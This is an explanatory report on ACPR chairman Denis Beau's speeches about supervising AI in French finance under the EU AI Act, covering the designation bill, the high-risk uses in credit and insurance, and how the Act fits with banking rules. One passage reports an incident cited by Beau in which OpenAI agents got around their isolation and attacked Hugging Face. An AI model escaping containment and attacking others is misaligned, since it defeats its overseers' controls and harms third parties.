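# Denis Beau on the ACPR's supervisory role under the EU AI Act

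## Who is Denis Beau, and what role would the AI Act give the ACPR?

Denis Beau is First Deputy Governor of the Banque de France, the French central bank. He is also designated chairman of the Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution (ACPR), the authority attached to the central bank that supervises banks and insurers. The governor holds the chair but can designate a deputy governor as representative, and Beau has that role. Since June 2024 he has spoken publicly about how the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, should work in finance and how the ACPR would enforce it.

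He has done so in five speeches and one article. Beau (2024), in *Le superviseur financier à l'heure de l'IA*, opened a seminar of the Association Europe Finances Régulations on 5 June 2024 by discussing what AI offers financial firms, its risks and how regulation should respond. He gave three more speeches, in December 2024, February 2025 and October 2025, the last in Lisbon, and published an article in November/December 2025. Beau (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle*, spoke to an association of securities lawyers in Paris on 9 September 2026 about risks to customers, cyber risk and the economic consequences of rapid adoption. The June 2024 and September 2026 speeches are in French, and quotations from them below are translations.

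### What the Act regulates

The AI Act imposes stricter duties on AI systems that pose greater risks to people. It bans a few practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements. The main duty for chatbots and deepfakes is to make sure people know that they are talking to a machine or looking at synthetic material. Most other AI systems carry no specific duties. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models that developers can build into many different products.

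A system can be high-risk under the AI Act because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device (Annex I), or because its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses (Annex III). That list includes two financial uses: assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, and assessing risks and setting prices in life and health insurance. Beau sums up the Act's requirements for high-risk systems as governance, data quality, fairness, transparency and human control.

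Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system professionally, has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions for use, keep a competent person in charge and monitor the system. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool from a software company is a deployer. If the bank builds the tool itself and uses it to score its own applicants, it is both provider and deployer.

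The Act takes the term "market surveillance authority" from product safety law, where it means the bodies that remove dangerous toys and faulty chargers from sale. Under the Act, this authority checks whether AI systems on the market or in use comply. It can demand the provider's documentation and, under certain conditions, the source code. If it finds a breach, it can order the firm to correct or withdraw the system. This is an unusual job for a banking supervisor, because the ACPR ordinarily examines a firm's capital, management and treatment of customers, whereas here it would examine a single system.

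### Why a financial supervisor

Everything Beau says about the ACPR's role depends on Article 74(6) of the Act. Under this rule, when a regulated financial institution places a high-risk system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, the market surveillance authority is the national authority that already supervises that institution under EU financial services law. The rule applies only if the system has a direct connection with the provision of financial services. A bank's tool for sorting job applications is also high-risk, since recruitment is on the Annex III list, but hiring staff is not a financial service, so on a plain reading another authority would oversee that tool. Because the rule covers systems that institutions merely use, the ACPR could examine the product of a software company that it does not otherwise supervise.

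As an exception, a member state may choose another authority under Article 74(7) "in appropriate circumstances", provided that it ensures coordination. Under the same paragraph, national authorities that come across information relevant to the supervisory work of the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest euro-area banks, should pass it on to the Bank without delay.

In June 2024 Beau called the choice of financial supervisors to apply the Act "sound". The Act is mainly about citizens' fundamental rights, while a financial supervisor must also protect financial stability and fight money laundering. Beau thought that an authority that applies both sets of rules is best placed to make them fit together, with guidance from the European supervisory authorities when the time comes. He added that the ACPR had worked on AI for several years and was ready. For example, it had already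 built a tool called LUCIA to assess the models that banks use to detect money laundering.

This is a good argument about coordination. A bank would have a real problem if its supervisor and a separate AI authority gave it different instructions about its credit model. The argument does less to reassure people whose main worry is rights. They may fear that an institution built around solvency will give less weight to a borrower's claim to equal treatment than a data protection authority would, and Beau is speaking for the body that gains the power. His partial reply is that the ACPR also protects customers, and in September 2026 he described the new task as a "natural extension" of that responsibility and of prudential supervision. In 2024 he also said that the ACPR did not intend to act alone, and he wanted closer cooperation among sectoral authorities because questions about AI overlap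 with competition and data protection.

### Where the French designation stands

Beau has spoken of the ACPR's role with more certainty than French law yet supports. In June 2024 he referred to the role that the regulation "is going to" give the ACPR, and in September 2026 he said without qualification that the ACPR will be in charge of the surveillance of these systems from December 2027. His own staff had been more careful in *Encadrement et surveillance de l'IA dans le secteur financier* (2026), an ACPR presentation to the industry on 1 July. Its first slide warns that everything in the presentation rests "on the hypothesis that the ACPR will be designated" and that Parliament must still approve the designation.

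That approval comes through a DDADUE bill, which France uses to adapt its law to several EU texts at once. The bill that came before the Senate, the upper house, in early 2026 had 70 articles on subjects from gas networks to fisheries, and very little of it concerned AI. According to the Sénat's *Ddadue 2026* (2026), a summary of the economic affairs committee's work of 4 February, Article 24 merely stated that AI systems are subject to the AI Act. The government was to name the responsible authorities later, by amendment. The committee considered it indispensable that the full Senate be able to debate the division of powers, and the four bodies it mentioned as examples did not include the ACPR. The omission probably means little, since the list was plainly incomplete and by July the ACPR had written that the DDADUE bill proposed its designation.

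The Senate passed the bill at first reading on 18 February 2026, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d'adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne* (2026). The government had chosen the accelerated procedure, which allows it to send a bill to a joint committee after a single reading in each house. On 3 December 2026, however, the journalist Pierre Januel reported in actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain* that Parliament had still not adopted the bill and that the government had just filed a new one. The new bill has 52 articles and covers the AI Act, among other subjects.

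The minister for the economy had presented the new text to the cabinet on 25 November, according to the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* (2026). The government also published the *Avis sur un projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d'adaptation au droit*, an opinion from the Conseil d'État, which advises it on draft laws. On 25 November, the official file, Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d'adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne*, contained the bill and its supporting documents but listed no steps in Parliament.

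In early December 2026, the ACPR's designation was still a proposal. The Senate had passed the bill that came to include it, but Parliament as a whole had not, and a second bill on the same regulation had just begun the legislative process. France is also late under the Act's timetable, since Article 70 gave member states until 2 August 2025 to publish contact details for their competent authorities.

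How much does this matter for Beau's prediction? Less than it may seem, I would say, if one reads Article 74(6) as it stands.

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in France, and by default it gives this role to the national financial supervisor. France could choose another authority only by using the exception in Article 74(7), and the government has instead proposed the ACPR. But the Act leaves the rules on penalties to each member state. Without a French law, the ACPR could have a task under EU law but no settled means of punishing firms that don't comply.

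### The digital omnibus and the new timetable

France now has more time to pass that law. The Act originally applied the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Firms were meant to rely on harmonised standards, which are technical specifications written by the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. A firm that follows them is presumed to comply. The standards were late, and according to a Sénat report of May 2026, that delay led to hurried negotiations on postponing some of the obligations.

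The European Commission had proposed the change on 19 November 2025 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. It wanted to tie the new date to the availability of standards. Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates, which let firms and supervisors plan. The negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, and the European Union (2026) then adopted the AI part as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. The date for credit scoring and insurance pricing is now 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Beau was referring to this date when he mentioned December 2027 in his speech. The presentations at the ACPR meeting give the following timetable.

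| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, for example for chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | New ban on "nudification" systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Regulatory sandboxes |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for Annex III high-risk systems, including the two financial uses |
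| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for Annex I high-risk systems |

Two smaller changes affect the ACPR's work. A provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it is on the Annex III list. The Commission wanted to free such providers from registering the system, but the final compromise keeps a simpler registration duty so that authorities can still see who has exempted themselves. The omnibus also lets more firms process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do so.

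The omnibus also gives the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models, exclusive competence over AI systems that run on such a model when the same company provides both the model and the system. Without an exception, the ACPR would have no authority over a credit-assessment product that an AI developer built on its own model.

The July presentations describe the exception for finance in two ways. According to the ACPR's slide, national authorities stay competent for systems that financial institutions use, but according to the slide of Félicien Vallet, head of the AI department at the data protection authority, they stay competent for systems whose provider is a financial institution. Few banks develop general-purpose models, so the second version would leave the ACPR little to supervise, while the first would cover every bank that buys such a product from an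 AI company. Both slides predate the regulation of 8 July, whose exact wording determines which systems the exception covers.

### Who would do what in France

The ACPR would be one of several French authorities enforcing the AI Act. Under the scheme the government made public in September 2025, the DGCCRF, the directorate for competition, consumer protection and fraud control, coordinates the market surveillance authorities and serves as the single point of contact. The Sénat committee's list also includes the DGE, the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise, and Arcom, the regulator of broadcasting and online platforms. For technical help, the ACPR counts on two state bodies with pooled expertise, PEReN for digital platforms and ANSSI for cybersecurity.

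The CNIL, the data protection authority, has the widest set of roles. Vallet's slides show it as an authority for several of the prohibited practices and as a market surveillance authority for high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement, and access to essential public and private services. Annex III lists credit scoring and insurance pricing under that last heading, along with welfare benefits and emergency calls. The CNIL and the ACPR would therefore share responsibility for the heading, with the ACPR supervising the two financial uses.

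The CNIL would keep a role even there. It enforces data protection law against banks and insurers, as it does against anyone else. The Act also treats it as one of the authorities that protect fundamental rights, and the omnibus requires market surveillance authorities to cooperate with them. If a person's loan application fails because of an automated score, the CNIL handles any complaint that the bank used personal data unlawfully, while the ACPR would deal with a scoring system that falls short of the Act's requirements on data quality or human control. A single faulty model could easily raise both issues.

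## Which financial uses of AI count as high-risk, and which risks does Beau see outside that list?

The AI Act's high-risk list has two financial uses, both in Annex III. Point 5(b) covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or give them a credit score, and point 5(c) concerns life and health insurance. Beau (2025), in *Implementing effective surveillance of AI in the financial sector*, names the same two. In September 2026 he spoke more loosely of pricing "in insurance", which would also include car and home policies, though the Act's list does not.

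Recital 58, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the reasons. A credit score often determines whether a person can borrow, and it can also determine whether they can rent a home or get an electricity or phone contract, so a system that discriminates can deny some people things they need. For life and health insurance, the recital refers to people's livelihoods and health, and says a badly designed system can lead to financial exclusion and discrimination. Both concerns are about harm to the customer. The risk that a system could ruin the bank or disrupt a market is not a reason to list it, which explains much of what the list leaves out.

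### How the Commission draws the line

The most detailed account of what counts as high-risk is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission later extended the consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so details may still change. Even the final text will be the Commission's interpretation of the Act and will not have the force of law. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reported complaints from business groups that the draft leaves legal uncertainties and risks classifying too many systems as high-risk.

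Under the draft, the only test for high-risk status is whether the intended purpose defined by the system's provider includes a use on the list. Human involvement doesn't change that status, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A bank's credit score, for example, remains high-risk even if a loan officer approves every decision.

Listed systems that do only a minor job, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory task, are exempt unless they profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate them automatically. The ACPR reads the draft as confirming that the two financial uses generally involve profiling, except for purely preparatory tasks, so few credit or insurance models are likely to qualify for the exemption. A firm also cannot gain the exemption by splitting a model into parts that look harmless, because the Commission treats linked systems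 as one if together they materially influence a decision about an individual. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work together.

### Credit

The Commission interprets creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay for a service or repay a loan. A credit score is any representation of this, whether a number, a ranking or a label. A scoring system can be high-risk even if the firm that produces the scores doesn't use them itself. For example, a credit agency's system is high-risk if landlords use its scores to choose tenants.

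Point 5(b) applies only to access to essential services. In the draft, these include bank accounts, mortgages, ordinary loans and higher credit-card limits, but not premium credit cards, loans for leisure or travel, or borrowing to trade securities. A provider relying on this distinction must show the market surveillance authority that its system serves only non-essential purposes. A lender that uses one score for all its personal loans could hardly show this. Point 5(b) also does not cover lending to companies, even if the bank checks the finances of an owner who backs the loan.

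A system used only to set a loan's interest rate also falls outside 5(b), even if it uses a credit score. An integrated system that both assesses the borrower and prices the loan is high-risk. This distinction is questionable, because a borrower charged a discriminatory rate has much the same complaint as one denied a loan, and the Act treats pricing in life and health insurance as a high-risk use in its own right.

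The Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The Commission reads this as covering systems whose main purpose is fraud detection, such as a tool that looks for forged payslips or identity cards. Such a tool stays outside 5(b) even if the bank later uses its output in a credit assessment.

Internal models, which large banks may use to calculate how much capital they need against possible loan losses, are harder to classify. A model that serves only this prudential purpose is not high-risk. But banking law also contains a "use test", which requires a bank to show that it uses the model's ratings in running its business, including in its lending decisions. The same model may therefore help to set the bank's capital and to decide who gets a loan. If it does both, the Commission counts it as high-risk. If the bank has a separate system for each purpose, only the credit-scoring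 system is high-risk, even if one feeds into the other.

That answer gives banks a reason to describe their models as separate, and it is hard to reconcile with the principle that linked systems count as one. The Commission leaves providers and market surveillance authorities to assess case by case whether there are one or two systems. In France, the authority would be the ACPR, which already deals with such models in its role as banking supervisor.

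The draft also limits what the ACPR would have to examine at first. High-risk systems that financial institutions put into service before the new rules apply in December 2027 need not comply until their design changes significantly, so a bank that makes only minor changes to its credit score could keep it outside the Act's requirements for years. For credit scores linked to capital models, the Commission would judge whether a change is significant partly by the definition of a material change in existing banking law.

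### Insurance

In point 5(c), risk assessment means evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, refuse or withdraw cover, or what terms to set. Pricing means working out the premium. A system used for either is high-risk. One of the Commission's examples is a model that predicts annual medical costs for a group of customers and uses the result to set each customer's premium.

The Commission reads "life and health insurance" fairly broadly, to include accident and sickness cover, private long-term care insurance and personal pensions. It also includes loan insurance, which pays off a mortgage or other loan if the borrower dies, because this is still life insurance even though its function is to protect a debt. It excludes insurance-based investment products, car insurance and home insurance.

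Whether 5(c) applies also depends on the stage of the process. It does not cover systems that check whether a claim is valid or calculate what the insurer owes, although a wrongly refused health claim can hurt a customer badly. Nor does it cover systems that help design new life insurance products without evaluating individuals. Unlike 5(b), 5(c) has no exception for fraud detection. A pricing system that also looks for fraud stays high-risk, unless the fraud feature is really a separate system.

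### Is a regression model AI?

These rules apply only if the model is an AI system as the Act defines it, and for many ordinary credit scores that is still uncertain. Banks commonly build scores with logistic regression, using data on past loans to calculate how much weight to give to income, existing debts, missed payments and other factors. The model then converts a new applicant's figures into a probability of default. Linear regression is similar but predicts a quantity, such as the expected cost of a claim. Both methods are much older than modern machine learning.

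The Act defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. A regression model derives its weights from data, but the weights usually stay fixed once the model is in use, and a trained person can read them. The ACPR counts seven criteria in the definition and considers it hard to apply.

The Commission issued separate guidelines in February 2025 to help clarify the definition of an AI system. Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods such as linear and logistic regression. Some in the industry take this to exclude all regression models. But it could also mean that regression is exempt only when it aids optimisation, in which case a regression-based credit score would still fall within the definition. The ACPR says the wording is ambiguous and leaves everyone concerned uncertain.

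European supervisors have tried to get the AI Act changed. On 13 March, the European Central Bank (2026) issued an own-initiative opinion on the digital omnibus. According to the consultancy iason, the opinion proposed clarifying how the Act treats generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and its insurance counterpart, EIOPA, also sought changes. The ACPR says that the attempt to amend the Act through the omnibus failed, and that the three institutions then used the consultation on the draft guidelines to argue for changes to Annex III, which the Commission can update. The Luxembourg bankers' association, ABBL, wants the Act to exclude both kinds of regression explicitly.

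Suppose two banks refuse the same applicant, one using a logistic regression and the other a neural network. If regression is not AI, only the second bank has to meet the Act's requirements. The case for excluding regression is that banks and supervisors have long experience with these models and can inspect them fairly easily, so the new duties might add cost without much benefit. That argument is reasonable for opacity but less convincing for discrimination, since a regression fitted to biased lending decisions can reproduce the bias. If regression is excluded, point 5(b) will cover mainly the newer forms of credit scoring rather than most of it.

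### Five systems

The table applies the draft guidelines to five systems, assuming that each one counts as AI.

| System | High-risk? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer-loan score | Yes, under 5(b) | It assesses an individual's ability and willingness to repay. A score used solely for travel loans would be outside. |
| Life insurance pricing model | Yes, under 5(c) | It helps to set premiums for individuals. |
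| Car insurance pricing model | No | Point 5(c) covers only life and health insurance. |
| Money-laundering detector | Normally no | It doesn't assess creditworthiness. It would be high-risk if the bank also meant to use it for that. |
| Trading algorithm | No | It decides on trades, not on a person's access to credit or insurance. |

The money-laundering detector is outside the high-risk list because detecting money laundering is not a listed purpose, as long as the bank keeps the detector separate from credit decisions. The exception that excludes the fraud detector does not apply, because the Commission does not regard money laundering as financial fraud.

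### What Beau sees outside the list

Beau considers the high-risk category "fairly limited" in finance, and three of the five systems above support that view. His 2025 article groups the uses outside the category by what or whom they could harm. Automated trading could endanger the financial system as a whole. AI in business lending, fraud prevention and anti-money laundering could expose individual firms to significant risks, and AI in home and car insurance could expose customers to them. He also mentions that errors in calibrating complex new models could cause systematic losses.

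Beau argues that the ACPR already has authority over AI systems outside the high-risk list, because banking and insurance rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. The ACPR's responsibility therefore extends to any AI system that creates prudential risks or risks in the treatment of customers, and to systems used against money laundering. He does not conclude from these risks that the list should be longer.

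Beau concedes in the article, however, that AI algorithms in finance are "currently not subject to very comprehensive oversight". His staff said more bluntly in their July 2026 presentation that the ACPR has the powers but in practice "does not use them yet" (translated). Existing insurance law thus protects a driver whose insurer uses a faulty pricing model, but the driver cannot assume that a supervisor has examined the model.

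This gap matters more because AI is already widespread. Beau said in September 2026 that a 2025 ACPR survey found almost all banks and insurers using AI in their actual operations, not just in trials. He gave no sample size or percentage. The finding covers any such use, so a firm with one document-reading tool counts the same as one that runs much of its business on AI.

According to the ACPR's July slides, the two high-risk uses are not firms' most common uses of AI today. Beau also cited a study by the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), the French markets regulator, which found uses including detecting fraud and market abuse, spotting investment opportunities and supporting financial advisers. None of these is on the high-risk list as such. If the ACPR looked only at high-risk systems, it would miss much of the AI that financial firms use.

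### The most advanced models

In the same speech, Beau described two risks from the development of AI more generally, neither of which depends on how a bank classifies its own systems. The first is that AI could reshape whole industries and push some companies into default, which would affect their lenders. The second is that investors have put so much money into AI that a sudden loss of confidence could cause a disorderly fall in markets. He presented this "bubble" as a matter of debate and did not predict a crash.

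Beau was more urgent about cyber risk. Attackers can use AI to find flaws in software, write malicious code and deceive people on a large scale. The AI systems inside banks and insurers are also becoming targets, partly because an intruder who takes over one may reach the sensitive data and other tools connected to it. Beau thinks DORA, the EU regulation on IT and cyber risk in finance, provides a robust framework for these risks. The AI Act adds cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems and for the most powerful general-purpose models.

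He said this framework is still "probably not sufficient" for the most advanced models, whose own designers struggle to control the dangers. He cited a summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents got around their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

This goes further than his remark about the "fairly limited" list. He could answer that concern by saying that sectoral rules fill the gap, since the ACPR can require a bank to manage its own models properly. But the ACPR has no such power over an AI developer that isn't a financial firm, let alone over a criminal who uses the developer's model against a bank. Beau therefore called for a stronger framework and said the ACPR was advocating specific safeguards internationally.

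The first is a gradual and controlled release of the most powerful models. The second is to reserve early access for "trusted partners", for example at the level of the G7 group of large advanced economies. Beau did not explain how this would work, but it would probably give banks and software companies time to use a new model to find and repair their weaknesses before attackers got access to it. Much would depend on who counted as a partner. A small bank without early access would still rely on others to find the flaws in its software and would need to install the repairs quickly.

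Beau also wants independent capacity to evaluate such models, particularly in Europe. The European Commission supports this aim in its recent action plan on AI and cybersecurity. Without that capacity, European authorities would have to rely largely on developers' own tests to judge whether a model was safe to release more widely.

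## How does Beau want the AI Act combined with existing financial rules?

From December 2027, a French bank that uses a credit-scoring system classed as high-risk under the AI Act will have to comply with both the Act and banking law. Prudential rules are meant to keep the bank solvent and the financial system stable, so they govern the institution's capital, organisation and controls. The AI Act is product-safety law for the whole economy, and it governs individual systems to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Beau draws this contrast in his 2025 article and accepts that the two approaches can lead to different assessments of risk.

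Beau thinks financial firms already have most of what they need to comply with the Act. In *Mastering AI in the financial sector*, Beau (2024) said in Paris on 11 December 2024 that the Act would not bring about a "Copernican revolution" in risk management. In his view, requirements such as data governance, auditable records and cybersecurity are familiar to firms that already have governance and internal control systems and must comply with DORA. He therefore said the ACPR would use the sector's existing principles of sound risk management as its "yardstick" for compliance with the Act. He made an exception for explainability and fairness, which he called entirely new challenges.

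### The Lisbon method

Beau (2025) presented *A compass to guide us toward intelligent AI supervision* at a conference in Lisbon on 27 October 2025. He asked supervisors to avoid "a literal interpretation of the texts" and to read the AI Act and the sectoral rules together, looking for what they share.

For a bank's credit score, the method would work roughly like this. The supervisor compares the AI Act with banking law and identifies where their requirements overlap. The bank reports on that overlap once, and a supervisor verifies it once. The bank then adds only the Act's "new elements"; Beau gives discrimination and algorithmic opacity as examples. The ACPR treats everything else as compliant with the Act once the bank meets the banking-law requirements. Supervisors share the relevant information so that none of them repeats another's check.

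Beau's own example was the risk management system, where existing rules already cover internal governance and cyber risk. The table extends the idea to other requirements. CRR and CRD are the EU's main prudential texts for banks, and Solvency II is the equivalent for insurers.

| AI Act requirement | Existing rule | What remains to add |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Internal governance under CRR/CRD; Solvency II Article 41 | Risks of discrimination and opacity |
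| Data governance (Article 10) | CRR Article 174 for capital models; Solvency II Article 82 for insurers' reserves | A search for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | DORA | Little or nothing in Beau's approach, although Article 15 names attacks specific to AI, such as corrupting the training data |
| Transparency and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | General rules on governance and internal control | Output that users can interpret, and people able to override the system |

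The method would spare banks from describing the same control committee to two authorities in two formats, and would leave the ACPR more time for the questions that are new to it. But it depends on supervisors trusting each other's work. For the largest French banks, the ACPR would often have to rely on the European Central Bank's judgement that governance is sound.

### How far the Act allows this

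Beau concedes in his article that the Act explicitly links its requirements to sectoral rules only in certain provisions for financial institutions. Those provisions differ in strength.

Articles 17(4) and 26(5) of the AI Act let financial institutions meet certain duties under the Act by complying with the internal governance rules in financial law. The provider of a high-risk system must have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for designing, testing and monitoring what it builds. Under Article 17(4), a provider that is a financial institution is deemed to have met most of this duty if it complies with those governance rules. Article 26(5) does the same for a financial institution's duty, as a deployer, to monitor the system.

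Article 9(10) gives firms less relief on risk management. A provider that already has risk management procedures under other EU law may combine them with the AI Act's. The firm then avoids running a second procedure, but the combined one must still contain everything in Article 9. Article 17(4) also excludes risk management, monitoring after launch and the reporting of serious incidents from the duties that a financial institution can meet through its governance rules.

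This matters because Beau used risk management as his example in Lisbon. He cited the Act's permission to combine procedures and concluded that firms should have to add only the new elements. That conclusion holds if a bank's existing procedure already covers the rest of Article 9, which compliance with CRD alone does not establish. The overlap may be nearly complete for the accuracy of a credit score, for example, and requiring a second set of tests would then be wasteful. But a procedure designed to protect the bank may do little to address how a wrong score affects the applicant.

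The strong provisions also apply only to financial institutions. A software company that sells credit scores to banks has no CRD governance to rely on and must build the whole quality management system itself.

The ACPR also cannot decide on its own what the Act means, because the Court of Justice has the final say on interpreting EU regulations. A rejected borrower could argue that the Act requires more than the ACPR checked. A bank that had followed the ACPR's lenient reading might then be found to have broken the law, even though it had met the supervisor's expectations.

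Much therefore depends on the European Commission, even though its guidelines would not bind the Court either. Beau said in Lisbon that explaining how the texts fit together was primarily the Commission's job and that it would publish guidelines "in the coming months". Earlier that October, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users to see guidelines on EU AI Act interplay* that guidelines on the Act's relationship with other EU laws were targeted for around the third quarter of 2026. The examples in that report were data protection, product safety, platform regulation and copyright, and did not include financial law.

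In March 2026, the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) still only promised guidance on how the Act interacts with financial services law, and said the Commission would work to avoid duplication. It described the Act's exceptions as "targeted derogations" for cases where the requirements are equivalent, and reminded Parliament that the two bodies of law pursue different objectives. This position is more cautious than Beau's. It is unclear whether the promised guidance had appeared by early December 2026. The draft guidelines of May 2026 address the separate question of which systems are high-risk.

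At the end of 2023, the ACPR and the markets regulator, the AMF, asked the HCJP, a committee of legal experts on the Paris financial centre, to study the legal effects of AI in finance. Redon-Magloire (2025) explains in *Rapport du HCJP du 20 juin 2025* that the committee devoted one of the four parts of its report to the need to fit the AI Act together with the other rules firms must follow.

### The evidence for similarity

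In his article, Beau says that the two sets of rules are compatible. He also describes the principles that sectoral law applies to AI as "very similar" to the Act's requirements, based on early results from work by the European supervisory authorities.

The EBA compared the Act with EU banking and payments law and concluded in November 2025 that there were no significant contradictions. According to Vixio's *No Structural Conflict Between EU’s AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes*, the comparison was meant to inform the Commission's guidelines on high-risk uses, and the EBA's chair, José Manuel Campa, told the Commission that the work would help manage potential overlaps.

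This supports Beau only in part. If two rules do not contradict each other, a bank can obey both, but obeying one does not guarantee that it obeys the other. The law firm Hogan Lovells similarly warns in *AI regulation in financial services* that the EBA's finding does not mean the two frameworks "integrate seamlessly".

Beau says EIOPA's work shows that insurance law imposes obligations "almost equivalent" to the Act's, with two minor differences. One concerns administrative duties, and the other is that insurance law adjusts the strictness of its requirements to each system's risk.

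EIOPA's *Opinion on AI governance and risk management*, addressed to national supervisors in August 2025, sets out familiar expectations on fairness, data governance, record-keeping, explainability, human oversight, accuracy and security. EIOPA derives them from general provisions that mostly predate the current wave of AI. The Insurance Distribution Directive, for example, requires firms to act honestly, fairly and professionally in their customers' best interests. EIOPA takes this to mean that an insurer should make reasonable efforts to remove bias from its data, monitor the results of its AI systems and give customers a way to complain.

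There are two reasons to be careful with this evidence. First, the opinion expressly excludes high-risk systems to avoid regulatory overlap, so it doesn't examine whether a life insurance pricing model that satisfies insurance law would also satisfy the AI Act. EIOPA does say that insurance law applies to such models too. Second, EIOPA says its approach is in line with the Act's principles and requirements, so some of the similarity exists because EIOPA read insurance law with the Act in mind.

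The differences Beau calls "minor" could also matter a good deal in practice. Under the opinion, an insurer assesses how much harm a system could do, then chooses measures in proportion. If it cannot fully explain how a system that processes text or images reached a result, and has no suitable alternative, it may compensate with better data governance or closer human oversight. Under the Act, a high-risk system must meet every requirement, so strong oversight does not remove the duty of transparency. The Act also imposes administrative duties that have no equivalent in banking law. A bank that builds its own high-risk credit-scoring system must declare that the system conforms to the Act and give it a CE marking, as a manufacturer does with a toy.

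### A model that is accurate on average

The two sets of rules have data quality requirements that look almost identical, but they use the word *bias* in different senses. Article 174 of the CRR applies to the statistical models that banks use to sort borrowers by risk when they calculate their capital. The model must predict well, must not distort the capital requirement and must be free of significant bias, and its data must represent the bank's actual borrowers. Article 10(2)(f) of the AI Act also requires an examination for bias.

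Suppose a model estimates the default risk of 10,000 people, 500 of whom belong to a small minority. In both the minority and the majority, 4% will default. The model predicts 4% for the majority but 8% for the minority, perhaps because it was trained on few examples from the minority. It therefore predicts 420 defaults in total, and 400 occur. A prudential supervisor could reasonably accept this error, because for the bank's capital it is small and on the cautious side.

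The model works differently for the minority. If the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 6%, it will turn away many people in the minority who are as likely to repay as the customers it accepts. The AI Act would require the provider to look for this kind of bias if it could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and Article 10(2)(g) requires measures to detect, prevent and reduce it.

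*L’équité algorithmique dans le secteur financier* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026) explains that banking's prudential rules address statistical bias but not potentially discriminatory bias, because they are concerned with risks to institutions, not to customers. It is a discussion paper by ACPR staff and does not state the authority's official position.

The example still would not prove a breach of the Act. Chhun and his co-authors define a disparity as any systematic difference between groups, a bias as a departure from a relevant standard such as accuracy, and discrimination as a bias that is unacceptable given the context, the harm and the law. The model above is clearly biased against the minority. Whether it discriminates in law would depend on whether the bank could justify the difference and on who the minority are, since a group defined by ethnic origin has legal protection that recent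 graduates may not have.

Correcting this model would also improve its predictions, so solvency and fairness don't conflict here. Achieving both is harder when the minority really does default more often, for instance because of past inequalities in education or employment. Removing the information that reveals this may make the model less accurate, while keeping it may perpetuate the disadvantage.

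In its 2011 *Test-Achats* judgment, the Court of Justice ruled against insurers charging men and women different premiums, even where statistics supported the difference. Insurers had to stop using gender to set prices from December 2012. A pricing model could therefore be accurate and good for the insurer's solvency but still unlawful. The judgment predates the AI Act, so the right to equal treatment does not depend on the Act. For high-risk systems, the Act adds a duty to check for such discrimination in advance.

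### Lending too much or too little

Conduct rules, which protect customers, require lenders to treat borrowers fairly. They apply to all consumer credit models, whether or not the AI Act classes them as high-risk. The latest consumer credit directive also bans lenders from using information from social networks to assess a borrower's ability to repay.

But under these rules, a lender assesses creditworthiness mainly to avoid giving people loans they cannot repay, a logic Chhun and colleagues call "protection by abstention" (translated). The AI Act is meant to stop lenders from wrongly refusing people who can repay. Insurance conduct rules similarly aim to stop firms from selling unsuitable policies, although French law also has special arrangements to help people obtain compulsory cover such as car insurance.

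In the example above, the model's excessive caution about the minority looks harmless under prudential rules and may even look protective under conduct rules. It is clearly a problem only under the AI Act and discrimination law. This makes the Lisbon method somewhat harder to apply. Beau is right that discrimination is one of the "new elements", but a bank cannot always deal with it by adding a chapter to its existing file. It may have to change the data, the model or its cut-off for granting loans, and a substantial change to a model that also sets the bank's capital could require a new prudential review.

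The method therefore seems to work best for organisation and paperwork, where firms can meet two laws with one committee, one set of records and one report. It works less well for decisions about who gets a loan. Beau answers that the ACPR already balances competing goals. That experience is relevant, but it doesn't settle how much accuracy a bank should give up for fairness, or how many more defaults it should accept.

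### Simplification and competitiveness

In December 2024, Beau said that using the ACPR's existing supervision was the best way to avoid making regulation more complex. In *Les fondations d’une IA de confiance dans le secteur financier*, Beau (2025) nonetheless called the regulation of AI risks a long-term asset for French and European competitiveness. He gave this speech in Paris on 4 February 2025, a few days before the city hosted an international AI summit. He argued that lasting innovation depends on trust, which in turn requires regulation, and admitted that this might sound "iconoclastic" (translated) at the time.

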